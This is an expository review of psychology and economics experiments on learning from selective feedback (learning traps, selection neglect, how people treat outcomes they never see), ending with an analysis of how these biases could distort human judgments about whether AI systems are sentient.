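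The full-feedback result is evidence against the idea that people simply remember bad outcomes better. Students with full feedback saw the value of every bad bean and had five seconds to study it, so a better memory for bad outcomes should have shown up in their answers too.

### New beans and bad advice

The first experiment's test also included 26 beans that had not appeared in the game. Students called just over 60 percent of them bad, including 61 percent of those equally similar to a good and a bad bean, and even 54 percent of those that most resembled a good one.

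The students' mistakes about familiar beans explain only part of this pessimism. Eiser, Fazio and two other colleagues had trained a simple neural network on the same beans. With full feedback, it classified them all correctly. When it got feedback only on the beans it "ate", it classified nearly all the bad beans correctly but only 70 percent of the good ones. It also classified too many new beans as bad, but only as many as its mistakes about familiar beans would predict. The students were harsher on new beans, and they were harsh even with full feedback. Fazio and colleagues conclude that people give more weight to a resemblance to something bad than to a resemblance to something good.

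The network changed its connections only after eating a bean, so it stored nothing about the beans it avoided, yet it still learned the bad beans better than the good ones. People may well fill in the missing outcomes through constructivist coding, but they don't need to do so to develop this bias.

In the last experiment, 75 students read handwritten notes that supposedly came from earlier players. The notes described circular beans with few speckles as good or as bad, and for some students this advice was false. Students falsely told that the beans were good ate them and lost energy, and by the fourth such bean they avoided them as often as students who had been accurately warned. Students falsely told that the beans were bad mostly avoided them throughout the game, and in the test they did far worse on these beans than any other group.

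General strictness cannot explain this result, because the mistakes involved one kind of bean. The effect depends on people believing the advice. In an earlier version with milder advice, about half the students acted on it at first, and only they showed the same pattern.

### A trap without bad luck or bad advice

In *The limits of learning*, Rich and Gureckis (2018) use "learning trap" to mean a stable false belief that survives extensive experience. The students with the false warning were in one. Bad luck can also create a trap. Someone who happens to pick a boring talk in a good lecture series may never go back and so never learn that the other talks are better. Researchers call this the hot stove effect.

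In *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It*, Rich and Gureckis (2015) describe a trap that can form when an outcome depends on two features and people attend to only one. This trap does not require luck or advice.

Suppose some applicants have changed jobs often (feature A) and some have no references (feature B). Applicants with both features always do badly, and everyone else does well. An employer first hires two people with neither feature, two with only B, and one with both. Only the person with both does badly. That person is also the only one who changed jobs often, so the employer decides to avoid such people and stops looking at references.

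The next 100 applicants are divided equally among the four types.

| Applicants | True outcome | Employer's decision | Outcome seen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 with neither feature | good | hire | yes |
| 25 with only B | good | hire | yes |
| 25 with only A | good | reject | no |
| 25 with both | bad | reject | no |

All 50 hires do well, so the employer never sees a mistake. The 25 hires with only B seem to confirm that references don't matter. The employer also turns away 25 good applicants, and so never hires the one type that would disprove the rule, people who changed jobs often and still do well. If the employer assumes that every rejection was correct, they will believe that 50 percent of applicants are suitable, when 75 percent are.

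### Why a lower threshold does not repair the rule

The strict employers in the earlier examples used sensible evidence but demanded too much of it, so they could correct the error by demanding less. An employer who looks only at job changes can't do this, because they can only distinguish applicants with A from those without. Hiring everyone or hiring only people without A is right 75 times in 100, and hiring nobody is right 25 times. An employer who looks at both features and rejects only the people who have both is right every time.

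Becoming more lenient could still help indirectly. If the employer hired some people with A, half of them would do well, and the employer might start to wonder how they differed from the others. But an employer who ignores references sees only a 50% chance that a person with A will do well, and hiring at those odds loses money on average if a bad hire costs more than a good one brings in.

Both kinds of error lower the selection rate. The employer in the example hires 50 percent of applicants when 75 percent are suitable, which could easily look like excessive caution. To tell the two errors apart, an experimenter has to check which cases a person rejects as well as how many.

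### Friendly and dangerous bees

In the 2015 experiment, 101 people played beekeepers. The cartoon bees had two or six legs, single or double wings, a striped or spotted body, and antennae or none, which made 16 varieties. Bees with one particular combination of two of these features, a quarter of the varieties, were dangerous. Harvesting honey from a friendly hive earned 2 cents, and trying a dangerous one cost 10. If someone noticed only one of the two relevant features, half of the hives they suspected would be dangerous, and trying the suspected hives would lose an average of 4 cents each time.

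After 64 decisions, everyone took a test without feedback. The full-feedback group was right 81.5 percent of the time and the selective-feedback group 71.5 percent. To check whether the selective group had simply guessed more, Rich and Gureckis also measured how closely each person followed a rule based on only one of the two relevant features. The selective group's choices matched such a rule 83 percent of the time, against 74 percent for the full-feedback group. Someone who used the correct rule perfectly would score 75 percent, because the one-feature rule and the correct rule disagree about only a quarter of the bees. The selective group scored higher than that, so its errors were partly systematic.

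The selective group also thought that 36 percent of the hives were dangerous, while the full-feedback group said 28 percent. The true figure was 25 percent. The difference between the groups just missed the usual standard for statistical significance, but it is in the direction we would expect if some people had learned to fear half of the bees.

In the 2018 experiments, about 45 percent of people with selective feedback settled on a one-feature rule, and only about 20 percent learned the correct rule. Most people with full feedback learned it.

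To find out what creates the trap, Rich and Gureckis ran simulations with ALCOVE, an exemplar model that gradually learns which features to attend to. The trap appeared only when the model had selective feedback and could narrow its attention. When the model received just as many outcomes, but on randomly chosen trials, it learned the correct rule. Like the bean network, it stored nothing when it got no feedback. Rich and Gureckis expected constructivist coding to make the trap worse.

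### The order of early experiences

The employer in the example fell into the trap partly because of the order in which the applicants arrived. Liu, Newell and colleagues tested the effect of order with a simpler bee game in *Examining the Relationship Between Early Experience, Selective Attention, and the Formation of Learning Traps* (2025). The bees had three features, two of them relevant, and participants gained 1 point for a safe bee and lost 3 for a dangerous one.

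In the misleading order, participants met dangerous bees before they had met all the safe types, so a single feature seemed to predict the danger. In the helpful order, they met every safe type before the first dangerous bee. A third group met the bees in random order. About 75 people took part in each condition. The table shows which rule they followed in the final test, after 96 practice decisions.

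| Feedback | Early order | Correct two-feature rule | One-feature rule | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Random | 72% | 5% | 23% |
| Full | Misleading | 72% | 8% | 20% |
| Full | Helpful | 84% | 4% | 13% |
| Selective | Random | 48% | 21% | 31% |
| Selective | Misleading | 40% | 43% | 17% |
| Selective | Helpful | 54% | 29% | 17% |

With selective feedback, the misleading order doubled the share of people in the trap. With full feedback, it had almost no effect because people soon saw outcomes that contradicted the simple rule. Liu and colleagues fitted a version of ALCOVE to the choices and found that attention was most uneven in the group with selective feedback and the misleading order. This evidence about attention is indirect because it comes from the same choices the model is meant to explain.

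In the random order, many more people learned the correct rule than in the 2018 experiments. Liu and colleagues had told participants beforehand that combinations of features predicted the danger perfectly, which probably helped.

With selective feedback, people who mostly used a one-feature rule finished with about 98 points, compared with 123 for those who used the correct rule and 85 for those who followed neither. Someone who gives up a simple rule without finding a better one can end up with a lower score.

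### Attempts to free people from the trap

Full feedback is the most reliable remedy, but researchers have also looked for ways to help people who don't have it.

Fazio and colleagues tried to get students to accept more beans. In one experiment, some students solved mazes in which an animal reached food and played a game about gaining points, while others solved mazes in which an animal escaped a predator and played a game about avoiding losses. The first group accepted 69 percent of the beans and the second 56 percent. In another experiment, students accepted 73 percent when good beans added 10 points and bad ones subtracted 2, but 63 percent when good beans added 2 and bad ones subtracted 10. In both experiments, the group that accepted more beans had a smaller gap between how well it learned the good beans and the bad ones, but the gap did not disappear.

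The trap with two features has been harder to prevent. The 2015 simulations suggested giving each bee distinctive details, so that people would treat it as an individual, or hiding a feature now and then, so that people would have to look at the others. Neither remedy did much good in the simulations after 64 decisions, though both helped after 320. When Rich and Gureckis tested various interventions on people for the 2018 paper, people still fell into the trap.

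Liu and colleagues' helpful order didn't work reliably either. It reduced the use of one-feature rules in a repeat of the experiment with more abstract pictures, but not in the original, and it didn't lead more people to the correct rule in either version. A revised order that showed dangerous bees more often did no better. Liu and colleagues suggest that one large loss early on may be enough to lead people into the trap, even if they have already met all the safe types.

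Changing the payoffs had a much larger effect. Liu and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment by Li, Gureckis and Hayes in which people earned 3 points for approaching a bee with both features and lost 1 for approaching any other. Far fewer people fell into the trap, which Liu and colleagues take as a sign that large losses matter more than large gains. But reversing the payoffs also changed what a one-feature rule leads people to do. Someone who believes that every bee with A is good will approach them all, lose points on those without B, and discover the mistake, as did the students who were wrongly told that the circular beans were good. So the experiment can't show whether smaller losses alone would have had the same effect.

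Making success rarer can also help people correct false beliefs, as it did in Bai and colleagues' hiring game. *The road not taken* describes a similar result by Harris and colleagues, whose participants encountered one of two equally good options more often at first. Participants kept their false impression of the other option when three in four choices succeeded, but lost it when only one in four did. Elwin corrected beliefs by asking people to learn, but this may not work in every task, since similar biases have persisted even when experimenters encouraged participants to optimize how they learned.

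Budiono, Hartley and Gureckis (2025), in *Decision rule inference limits social escape from learning traps*, ran five experiments in which trapped learners watched a partner who used the best rule. Some escaped, but most did not. In the hiring example, an employer who watches a more successful colleague hire some frequent job changers and reject others still has to work out that the references explain the difference.

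### Children and adults

Young children seem to learn the wrong rule less often than adults. Liquin and Gopnik (2021), in *Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults*, used wooden blocks with spots or stripes in black or white. Three of the four combinations were "zaffs", which lit up a happy face on a machine and earned players a star or a sticker. The fourth produced a sad face, and players lost two stars or stickers. Players decided 16 times whether to put a block on the machine.

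The 42 adults put only 59 percent of the zaffs on the machine, and this share did not rise during the game. Afterwards, 10 percent of the adults classified the four types of block correctly, and 69 percent followed a rule based on pattern or color alone. The 64 children, aged four to seven, put 84 percent of the zaffs on the machine, and 70 percent of the children classified the blocks correctly.

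The comparison favors the children. Liquin and Gopnik excluded another 31 children whose answers contradicted outcomes they had seen. A child who had tried all four types could pass this check only by giving the correct answers. If those 31 are counted, 47 percent of the children classified the blocks correctly, which is still far higher than the percentage of adults who did. The children also had a memory aid, because the blocks they had tried stayed in view, sorted by outcome. A third study used the same procedure and exclusion rules for both age groups, and the children again explored more and learned better.

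In the third study, children and adults both expected a block that resembled a bad one to be bad too, but the children were more willing to try it anyway. The study found no sign that children explore more because they don't expect such blocks to be bad. In a fourth study, children learned like adults when they saw the kind of evidence that adults usually collect, and adults learned like children when they saw the kind that children collect. So the adults were able to learn the correct rule, but when they chose for themselves, they didn't collect the evidence they needed.

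Blanco, Turner and Sloutsky (2023), in *The benefits of immature cognitive control*, give attention a larger role. In their task, the features that mattered changed without warning. Children who had spread their attention widely from the start were less likely to miss the change than adults, who had concentrated on fewer features. The two explanations are compatible, since a person must both try the doubtful cases and notice what distinguishes them. However, wide attention is not enough on its own. In the bee game, the people who followed neither rule seem to have spread their attention about as widely as those who found the correct one, but they had trouble connecting the features with the outcomes.

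The children did not earn more than the adults, despite their better understanding. In the first two studies, children finished with an average of 9.4 stickers and adults with 9.6 stars. A player who used a one-feature rule from the start would have finished with 12, and a player who put every block on the machine would have finished with 8. Older children earned more than younger ones, mainly because they put fewer losing blocks on the machine.

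## Experiments in which people ignore missing outcomes or read them differently

Elwin's recruitment officers assumed that the applicants they rejected were unsuitable. By contrast, the computer models of the bean and bee games stored nothing about the cases they avoided, yet they made many of the same mistakes as people. Experiments by economists suggest that people, too, often ignore missing outcomes and treat the cases they have seen as representative of all cases, an error called selection neglect. Like positivist coding, selection neglect biases beliefs in the opposite direction from constructivist coding.

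### Numbers that never appeared on the screen

In *What You See Is All There Is*, Enke (2020) asked people to estimate the average of six numbers. A computer drew each number at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150. Participants saw one of the six and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. They then saw all the remaining numbers that were on the same side of 100 as their guess. If there were fewer than three such numbers, the computer added others from the remaining ones at random to make three.

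In one round, the first number was 150. People who then guessed high saw 110, 150 and 110, but not the other two numbers, 50 and 90. They knew the rule, so they could work out that both hidden numbers were below 100 and should average about 70. Counting each as 70 gives an estimate of 110, which happened to be exactly right. Averaging only the four visible numbers gives 130.

The 74 people who did this task gave an average estimate of 119 in that round. A control group of 40 people saw a 70 in place of each hidden low number, and their average estimate was 110.

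Few people consistently made a partial correction for the hidden numbers, although the average of 119 might suggest that most did. Enke classified 224 people in three versions of the task by the kind of answer they gave most often. About 60 percent either got the answer right or left the hidden numbers out completely. Fifty-one people, just under a quarter, left them out completely or almost completely. Most of the others did not stick to any one method.

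Participants had passed a quiz on the rule, and when Enke asked them directly for the average of numbers above 100 or below 100, almost 80 percent answered correctly. Most therefore knew enough to correct the error. Learning the true average after each of several practice rounds did not reduce the error.

People might have remembered the hidden numbers but wrongly counted each as 100, the average of all the possible numbers. To test this, Enke had 75 people estimate the average of eight numbers after seeing four that the computer had picked at random. The correct method was then to count each of the other four as 100, so if the visible numbers averaged 130, the best estimate would be 115. But many people again gave the average of the numbers they saw, and the mix of correct and incorrect methods was much the same as before.

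Someone who assumed that the hidden numbers were like the visible ones would also say 130, so the estimates can't rule out this kind of filling in. The effect of a simple reminder makes that explanation less likely.

### A reminder about the hidden numbers

Enke gave 72 people a hint, both in the instructions and on the screen where they entered their estimates, to pay attention to the numbers the computer had not shown them. On a scale where 0 is the correct estimate and 1 is the estimate that leaves out the hidden numbers, the average was 0.30 with the hint and 0.50 without it, and the median was 0.10 with it and 0.50 without. The hint reduced the error without adding any facts, so many people had probably not been thinking about the hidden numbers. Others may have thought of them but not known how to allow for them, since the error did not disappear.

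Harder arithmetic made the error worse. In two further versions of the task, every number below 100 was a 70, so the hidden numbers were equally easy to work out for people who had guessed high. The numbers above 100 were all 130 in the simple version, but included 104, 128 and 148 in the complex one. The average error was about 0.3 higher on the same scale in the complex version. People who are busy with the information in front of them seem less likely to think about what is missing.

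Disagreement with other people did not help participants correct their estimates. In Enke (2017), an earlier version of *What You See Is All There Is*, participants joined a red or blue group according to their first number and mostly saw the numbers of others in their group. Some then saw the estimates of two other people who had received the same information. Very few changed their own estimate, whether it was right or wrong.

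### Judging risky projects by the ones that went ahead

Esponda and Vespa (2018), in *Endogenous sample selection*, had 134 participants learn from experience whether to recommend a risky project or a safe one in each of 100 rounds. The risky project paid 5 if it was good and 1 if it was bad. The safe project paid between 1.25 and 4.75; the amount changed from round to round, and participants knew it before they decided. Two computers also made recommendations, and the majority determined which project went ahead. Participants learned whether the risky project was good only if it went ahead.

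Only a quarter of the risky projects were good, but participants did not know this. For 68 participants, the computers voted at random. For the other 66, the computers always voted for a good project, and each voted for a bad one a third of the time.

Suppose 100 risky projects come up and the computers have this expertise. Both computers back all 25 good projects, which therefore go ahead whatever the participant recommends. Of the 75 bad projects, both computers back about 8, and exactly one backs about 33. The participant's vote matters only for those 33, which are all bad, so the best policy is never to recommend the risky project.

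The table shows what participants would see under three policies.

| Participant recommends the risky project | Good projects seen | Bad projects seen | Share of visible projects that are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 25 | 8 | 75% |
| Half the time | 25 | 25 | 50% |
| Always | 25 | 42 | 38% |

The more cautious participants are, the higher the success rate they see among risky projects. Selection neglect therefore makes it hard to stay cautious, because the high success rate encourages people to take more risks. Constructivist coding makes it easier to stay cautious.

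In the group whose computers had expertise, 56 percent of the visible risky projects were good. On average, participants estimated that 48 percent of all risky projects were good, when the true figure was about 25 percent. In the other group, 25 percent of the visible projects were good, and the average estimate was 31 percent.

The group with expert computers also took more risks. Among people who had settled on a policy by the end, those in this group turned down safe payments of up to 2.29 on average, compared with 1.90 in the other group. The *Supplement to “Endogenous sample selection”* (2018) gives almost the same gap for all participants, 2.26 against 1.88. Only three people in the group with expert computers could correctly explain the best policy.

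These estimates are hard to reconcile with constructivist coding. In the group with expert computers, every risky project that did not go ahead was bad, so participants who stored them all as bad would have estimated 25 percent, the true figure. In the other group, doing the same would have produced an estimate of roughly 10 percent. Both groups' estimates were far higher.

However, participants had little reason to store these projects as bad. They knew nothing about any particular risky project and could turn one down because the safe payment was high. By contrast, an employer who rejects an applicant over a poor test score has formed a view of that applicant.

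Participants partly corrected for selection. They became more cautious after seeing a bad project, and the change was about four times as large if their own vote had been decisive. This brought them closer to the best policy, but their vote was decisive in only a third of the rounds. They also had little incentive to do better. With expert computers, someone who was indifferent to risk and took the visible projects as typical would earn about 94 percent as much as someone with the best policy.

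People may keep using a wrong method even when they see every outcome. In *Mental Models and Learning*, Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel (2024) told people that 15 percent of cases were positive and that a test was right 80 percent of the time. If the test is positive, the chance that the case is positive is 41 percent. The average estimate of this chance was 64 percent at first and still 54 percent after 200 rounds with full feedback. The researchers told another group after the first round if their answer was wrong, and that group's final average was 43 percent. People may need a reason to doubt their method before they learn much from the outcomes.

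### A blank screen that can mean success or failure

A blank screen can also be feedback. In *The Role of Informative and Ambiguous Feedback in Avoidance Behavior* (Moustafa, Sheynin and Myers, 2015), 199 students sorted four pictures into categories A and B over 160 trials. For two of the pictures, a right answer won 25 points and a wrong answer produced a blank screen. For the other two, a wrong answer lost 25 points and a right answer produced a blank screen, so a blank could mean either a missed reward or an avoided loss. Each picture belonged to its usual category only 80 percent of the time. Participants could also skip a trial without winning or losing points.

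How people read the blank affects what they can learn. If a blank feels as good as a win, right and wrong answers to the first two pictures seem equally good, so people have no reason to prefer the right one. They can still learn the other two, and they have little reason to skip them because a right answer seems to earn a reward. If a blank feels as bad as a loss, people can learn the first two pictures, but any answer to the other two seems to bring a bad result, so skipping them seems best.

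Moustafa and colleagues estimated how each participant interpreted the blank by fitting a learning model in which its value could range from −1 (as bad as a loss) to +1 (as good as a win). The fitted value was higher for people who never skipped a trial than for those who did, and people who skipped more often tended to have lower values. People with the same instructions thus seem to have interpreted the same blank quite differently.

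This evidence is indirect because Moustafa and colleagues inferred the values from participants' choices, including their choices to skip. The model also gave each person a single value for the blank, but someone who had worked out which pictures could lose points would know that a blank was a good outcome for those pictures and a bad one for the others.

After skipping a trial, about half of the participants also saw an answer that would have won or lost points. These participants skipped less often than the others and scored fewer points overall, although Moustafa and colleagues had reasoned that the information should make people skip more often if they dislike not knowing. Information about avoided cases had helped people learn in the bean and bee games, so whether it helps seems to depend on the task.

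### Beliefs about the option not chosen

An employer with two finalists for one job rejects one by hiring the other. The employer can then use the new hire's performance to guess how the rejected finalist would have done.

Choosing can change people's preferences even when they see no outcomes. Luettgau, Tempelmann and colleagues (2020), in *Decisions bias future choices by modifying hippocampal associative memories*, taught people to associate six Japanese characters with three foods, two per food. Participants then chose repeatedly between characters for different foods without seeing the foods. Later, they preferred a character they had chosen to the other character for the same food, and were less likely to pick a character they had rejected. In another experiment, participants chose one character about as often as they rejected it, and their preference for it did not noticeably change.

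Constructivist coding would also make people think less of something they had rejected without seeing an outcome. But Luettgau and colleagues attribute the effect to a change in how strongly people associate the character with its food, which doesn't require people to invent an outcome. Participants might also have learned to say yes to one character and no to another. Another experiment provided evidence against this explanation for the chosen characters but could not rule it out for the rejected ones.

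In the main experiment of *Memory and decision making interact to shape the value of unchosen options* (Biderman and Shohamy, 2021), 235 people chose between pairs of paintings and later saw which of their choices had made money at an auction. They then estimated which of the rejected paintings had made money. They picked 54 percent of the rejected paintings when the chosen one had failed, but only 39 percent when it had succeeded. The instructions did not say that the results of the two paintings were related. In four other experiments, people's choices between rejected paintings showed the same tendency.

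These participants filled in missing outcomes using the chosen painting's result as well as what they had expected when they chose. They thought better of a rejected painting when the chosen one failed, which they would have had no reason to do if they had stored every rejected painting as a failure. If the same thing happens in hiring, a bad hire will improve the employer's opinion of the other finalist and a good hire will lower it.

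Only 22 of the 235 people said they had assumed that a rejected painting did well if the chosen one did badly, and the effect remained when Biderman and Shohamy excluded them. It was stronger in people who remembered the pairs better. Biderman and Shohamy suggest that comparing two options links them in memory.

In *Computational mechanisms underlying latent value updating of unchosen actions*, Ben-Artzi, Kessler and colleagues (2023) found a similar effect when people saw results immediately. Each of 178 people chose between two of four cards in every round. Sometimes a card they had just rejected came up again beside a card that had not been in the last pair. They chose the rejected card 43 percent of the time if their last choice had turned out well, and 49 percent if it had not. The effect was no stronger after slow or difficult decisions, though it might have been if careful comparison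 were the cause.

In the model that fitted these choices best, people keep one score for how things go when they choose a card and another for how things go when they reject it, without inventing outcomes for rejected cards. If they choose card A over card B and win, their score for rejecting B rises, so they become more likely to reject B again. This model fitted better than two others in which people change their estimate of the rejected card in the opposite direction to their estimate of the chosen one. A good hire could make an employer less likely to consider the other finalist in future, even if the employer had no belief about how that person would have performed.

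### What decides between ignoring and filling in

The experiments differ in what people knew about the hidden cases and in what kept the outcomes hidden.

| Experiment | Did people see and judge the hidden case? | What determined which outcomes stayed hidden? | Common response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company experiment | Yes | Their own decision | Acted as if rejected companies had made losses |
| Enke | No | A computer, usually following their first guess | Ignored the hidden numbers or corrected for them |
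| Esponda and Vespa | No, they knew only that it existed | A majority vote | Mostly ignored the hidden projects |
| Moustafa and colleagues | Yes | The picture and their answer | Read a blank as good or bad news |
| Biderman and Shohamy | Yes, against an alternative | Their own choice | Inferred the opposite of the visible result |

People may fill in a missing outcome mainly when they have judged the case themselves and so have an expectation to store. This would explain why people ignored the hidden cases in the two economics experiments but not in the others. But the experiments differ in many other ways, and none varied this factor alone. Enke's hint reminded people of the hidden numbers but did not let them see or judge any.

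Whether people make the selection themselves seems to matter less. When feedback depends on the outcome, as with the magazine that reports only profits, people don't choose which outcomes they see, yet they still seem to fill in the missing ones. Enke's participants ignored hidden numbers to a similar extent whether the computer selected them according to the first guess or at random. Neither comparison fully tests this, because participants in the first case didn't make the selection and those in the second didn't judge the hidden cases.

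People still seem to make these mistakes when the situation is explained in advance. Enke's participants knew exactly how the computer chose which numbers to show, and many still ignored the rest. Ben-Artzi and colleagues also analyzed the choices of 49 people who were given instructions stressing that one card's result was unrelated to the value of the others, and who were tested on this. They still chose a card they had rejected less often when the card they picked instead had won (45 percent) than when its result was disappointing (51 percent).

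A reminder at the moment of judgment worked better. This is the best-tested of the explanations, because Enke randomly assigned who saw the reminder and who did harder arithmetic. But none of the participants in those tests had judged and rejected the hidden cases themselves. When an employer has rejected applicants, a reminder about them might only bring back the belief that they were unsuitable.

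The kind of judgment people make could also matter. Enke asked participants for an average, while those in the company experiment decided about new cases. An employer might forget the rejected applicants when estimating how many people in the pool were suitable, but remember one of them when a similar person applies. This can't be the whole explanation, because Elwin's participants filled in the missing outcomes even when they judged the pool as a whole.

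A direct test could use pairs of participants. One person would judge 100 applicants and see how the hires turned out. The other would see the same hires and results, but learn only how many other people had applied. Both would then estimate how many of the 100 were suitable. If people fill in a missing outcome because they judged the case, the first person's estimate should usually be too low and the second's too high.

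## Which errors the experiments predict for judges of machine sentience

Someone who decides that an AI system is sentient, and treats it accordingly, may never find out whether they were right. In the experiments, only mistaken negative decisions stayed hidden, but here mistaken positive decisions can stay hidden too. The experiments' predictions therefore depend on what people treat as feedback in place of the truth.

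No published experiment appears to have tested judgments of machine sentience under selective feedback, so any prediction has to come from studies of invented companies, job applicants, passengers, beans and bees. An experimenter can decide which cartoon bees are dangerous but can't decide which real chatbots feel anything, so an experiment on sentience would also need invented machines.

### Sentience in the terms of the experiments

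*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) defines consciousness as the capacity for subjective experience. Sentience is the capacity for subjective experience that feels good or bad, such as pleasure or pain. A system that saw colors but liked and disliked nothing would be conscious but not sentient. Because most tests and surveys cover consciousness or subjective experience in general, a positive answer doesn't show whether a system is sentient, although a negative answer rules sentience out.

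In the experiments' terms, the case is an AI system, the positive decision is to treat it as sentient, and the outcome is whether it is sentient. Judges make a false positive when they give moral consideration to a system that feels nothing, and a false negative when they withhold it from one that feels.

What counts as one system is less obvious. In *From cacophony to hierarchy*, Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) describe several candidates distinguished by the philosopher David Chalmers. The thing a user talks to might be the model, the hardware running it, a "thread" tied to a single conversation, or a "virtual instance" that can persist across conversations. There are a few dozen models to judge but millions of threads.

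Chandaria and colleagues mention that treating a system as sentient could mean letting it leave conversations, spending resources on it, and giving it rights that could rule out intrusive monitoring or deceptive safety tests. People would soon see the drawbacks of these measures and how the system behaved, but they would not learn whether it felt anything.

### What evidence judges can get

A system's own reports are the easiest evidence to collect, but Comșa (2026), in *AI and Consciousness*, explains why this evidence is weak. Language models learn to imitate human writing, which is full of descriptions of experience, so they can produce such descriptions without having experiences. Developers then train them to answer questions about consciousness neutrally. In March 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Flash answered the question "Are you conscious?" with a flat denial, which Comșa considers very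 likely a product of that training. Sometimes the imitation is obvious, as when a model describes reading its draft aloud to check the flow.

Behavior in games is another source of evidence. Scientific American described an experiment by Zakharova and her colleagues in which language models could score points, but some options carried a stipulated pain penalty or pleasure reward. Some models gave up points to avoid the pain or get the pleasure, and did so in most of their responses once the stipulated pain or pleasure passed a critical level. Gemini 1.5 Pro always put avoiding pain ahead of scoring the most points. But human writing contains many descriptions of people avoiding pain, so a model trained on it could pass the test by imitation. Birch (2024), in *Testing for Sentience in AI*, calls this the gaming problem.

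Other researchers check a system against lists of features that are important in theories of consciousness. The research organization Rethink Priorities describes one such project in *First-ever systematic, probabilistic benchmark of AI consciousness*. Experts assessed more than 200 indicators in humans, chickens, the best language models of 2024 and ELIZA, a very simple language program from the 1960s. A statistical model then used their answers to estimate the probability of consciousness from each of 13 theoretical perspectives.

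Chandaria and colleagues sort theories of consciousness by the level of description they treat as critical, from outward behavior to an organism's relationship with its environment. In their illustrative assessments, the probability that current language models have the capacity for consciousness ranges from below 0.01 to about 0.8, depending on how much credence one gives each level and how one reads the evidence. They warn against treating this as an empirical range. Their method gives sensible results for a human and a thermostat, but no machine between those two has a known answer to check it against.

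*A Cross-Entropy Audit (CEA) for Consciousness Tests* (2026) examined what happens when researchers apply tests designed for brain recordings to language models. These tests concern whether information is available to the rest of a system, not whether the system feels anything. On simulated data that varied gradually, the unmodified human test still reported two distinct states in 651 of 1,000 runs at its least favorable setting. The audit could count these errors because the data were made for it and the correct answer was known. Nobody has independently established labels for felt experience in a real machine, so errors in judging it can't be counted this way.

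A judge can still combine the indicators into a single number for each system, as an employer combines a test and an interview, and set a threshold. But calculating d' would require one group of machines known to be sentient and another known not to be. Without those groups, the judge cannot tell whether the tests separate sentient machines from the others well or not at all. *The state of AI consciousness research* says a definitive test is unlikely any time soon.

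### Starting beliefs and thresholds

Dreksler and colleagues surveyed 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults in May 2024. The median researcher put the probability that AI systems already had subjective experience at 1 percent, and the median member of the public put it at 5 percent. The means were higher, at 12 and 16 percent, because a minority in each group gave high figures. The median estimates for 2034 were 25 percent among researchers and 30 percent among the public. For 2100, they were 70 and 60 percent.

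Other surveys use yes-or-no questions. In *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026) report that in late 2024, 17 percent of 1,099 US adults believed sentient AI existed, 45 percent said it did not, and 38 percent were not sure.

None of these figures is a base rate. Someone can think there is a 5 percent chance that any AI is sentient without believing that 5 systems in every 100 are. Many systems have similar designs, so perhaps nearly all are sentient or none are. Some of the answers may also not express beliefs. *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026) distinguishes several attitudes that could lead a person to call a chatbot conscious, some of which involve less commitment to the truth of that claim than others.

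The survey by Dreksler and colleagues also gives a rough idea of people's thresholds. They asked how confident people would need to be that a system had subjective experience before granting it at least some moral consideration. The median answers were 65 percent among researchers and 67 percent among the public. If a false negative is k times as bad as a false positive, it makes sense to say yes when

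probability > 1 / (1 + k)

A threshold of 65 percent implies that k is about 0.54, so a false positive is nearly twice as bad as a false negative. Someone who thought a false negative ten times as bad as a false positive would set the threshold at 9 percent. Chandaria and colleagues think that denying consciousness to a system that has it is potentially the more severe error, because people could cause suffering on an enormous scale. By that standard, most respondents' thresholds are too high even if every probability they give is right. Feedback would not settle this disagreement, because it is about values.

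### One hundred systems

Suppose that a judge assesses 100 AI systems, 30 of which are sentient. The judge accepts 30 systems as sentient, of which 18 are, and rejects 70, of which 12 are sentient. The judge is right 76 times, with a d' of about 1.2.

If the judge learned the truth about only the accepted systems, they would be in the same position as participants in the standard experiment. A constructivist, who assumes that every rejection was right, would conclude that 18 percent of all systems are sentient. A positivist, who ignores the rejected systems, would conclude that 60 percent are, since 18 of the 30 accepted systems were sentient.

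If nobody ever reveals the truth and the judge stores every decision as correct, a judge who accepts 30 of 100 systems as sentient will believe the base rate is 30 percent. In this example that is right, but only because the judge happened to accept 30. A judge who accepted 10 would believe 10 percent, and a judge who accepted 30 would still believe 30 percent if none of the systems were sentient.

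The next table shows how these beliefs would affect the following 100 systems if 30 are again sentient and the judge accepts as large a share of systems as they believe to be sentient.

| What the judge stored | Believed base rate | Systems accepted | Sentient systems rejected | Non-sentient systems accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth about acceptances, rejections as correct | 18% | 18 | 18 | 6 |
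| Every decision as correct | 30% | 30 | 12 | 12 |
| Truth about acceptances only | 60% | 60 | 4 | 34 |

The constructivist rejects 18 sentient systems instead of 12 but is still right about 76 times in 100. The positivist rejects only 4, but correct decisions fall to 62.

If both judges kept getting feedback on the systems they accepted, the positivist's estimate would move closer to the truth, from 60 percent to 49, but the constructivist's would move further away, from 18 percent to 12. The constructivist's error is worst when the tests are poor, as they may well be for AI. With worthless tests, the constructivist's estimate would start at only 9 percent.

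### When only a mistaken yes seems to come to light

Some events seem to prove that a positive judgment was wrong. If engineers find that a system's moving description of distress came from an instruction to play a character, people who believed it will probably feel they made a mistake. The model's description of reading its draft aloud was similar evidence against believing it. Such events rarely follow a denial of sentience. Once a company has retired a system it regarded as a tool, almost nothing could show that the system had felt pain.

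Comșa notes that doctors often misdiagnose patients with disorders of consciousness, because some patients who do not respond still show neural signs of awareness. Brain recordings can reveal such mistakes because researchers have studied the same signs in people who can report what they experience, but researchers have no comparable group of machines.

If judges find out when they wrongly accept a system as sentient but not when they wrongly reject one, the company and hiring experiments predict that they will become too reluctant to accept systems. Constructivist coding would have this effect, but so would a threshold that rises after every discovered mistake, so the prediction does not depend on which account of memory is correct.

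Exposing an imitation does not show that a system feels nothing, however. Comșa considers self-reports unreliable as evidence either for or against consciousness, so the engineers have only removed a reason for saying yes. A careful judge would return to the probability they held before hearing the report, while a careless one would count the earlier yes as a false positive.

The costs of a positive decision invite the same error. Suppose that half of the 30 accepted systems prove expensive or troublesome, and that this has nothing to do with sentience. Nine of these 15 systems are then sentient. A judge who treats all 15 as mistakes, and every rejection as correct, will believe that 15 percent of systems are sentient. In general, this judge's belief is

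believed base rate = selection rate × share of acceptances the judge does not regret

The formula does not include sentience, so the judge would reach the same 15 percent whether all 100 systems were sentient or none were.

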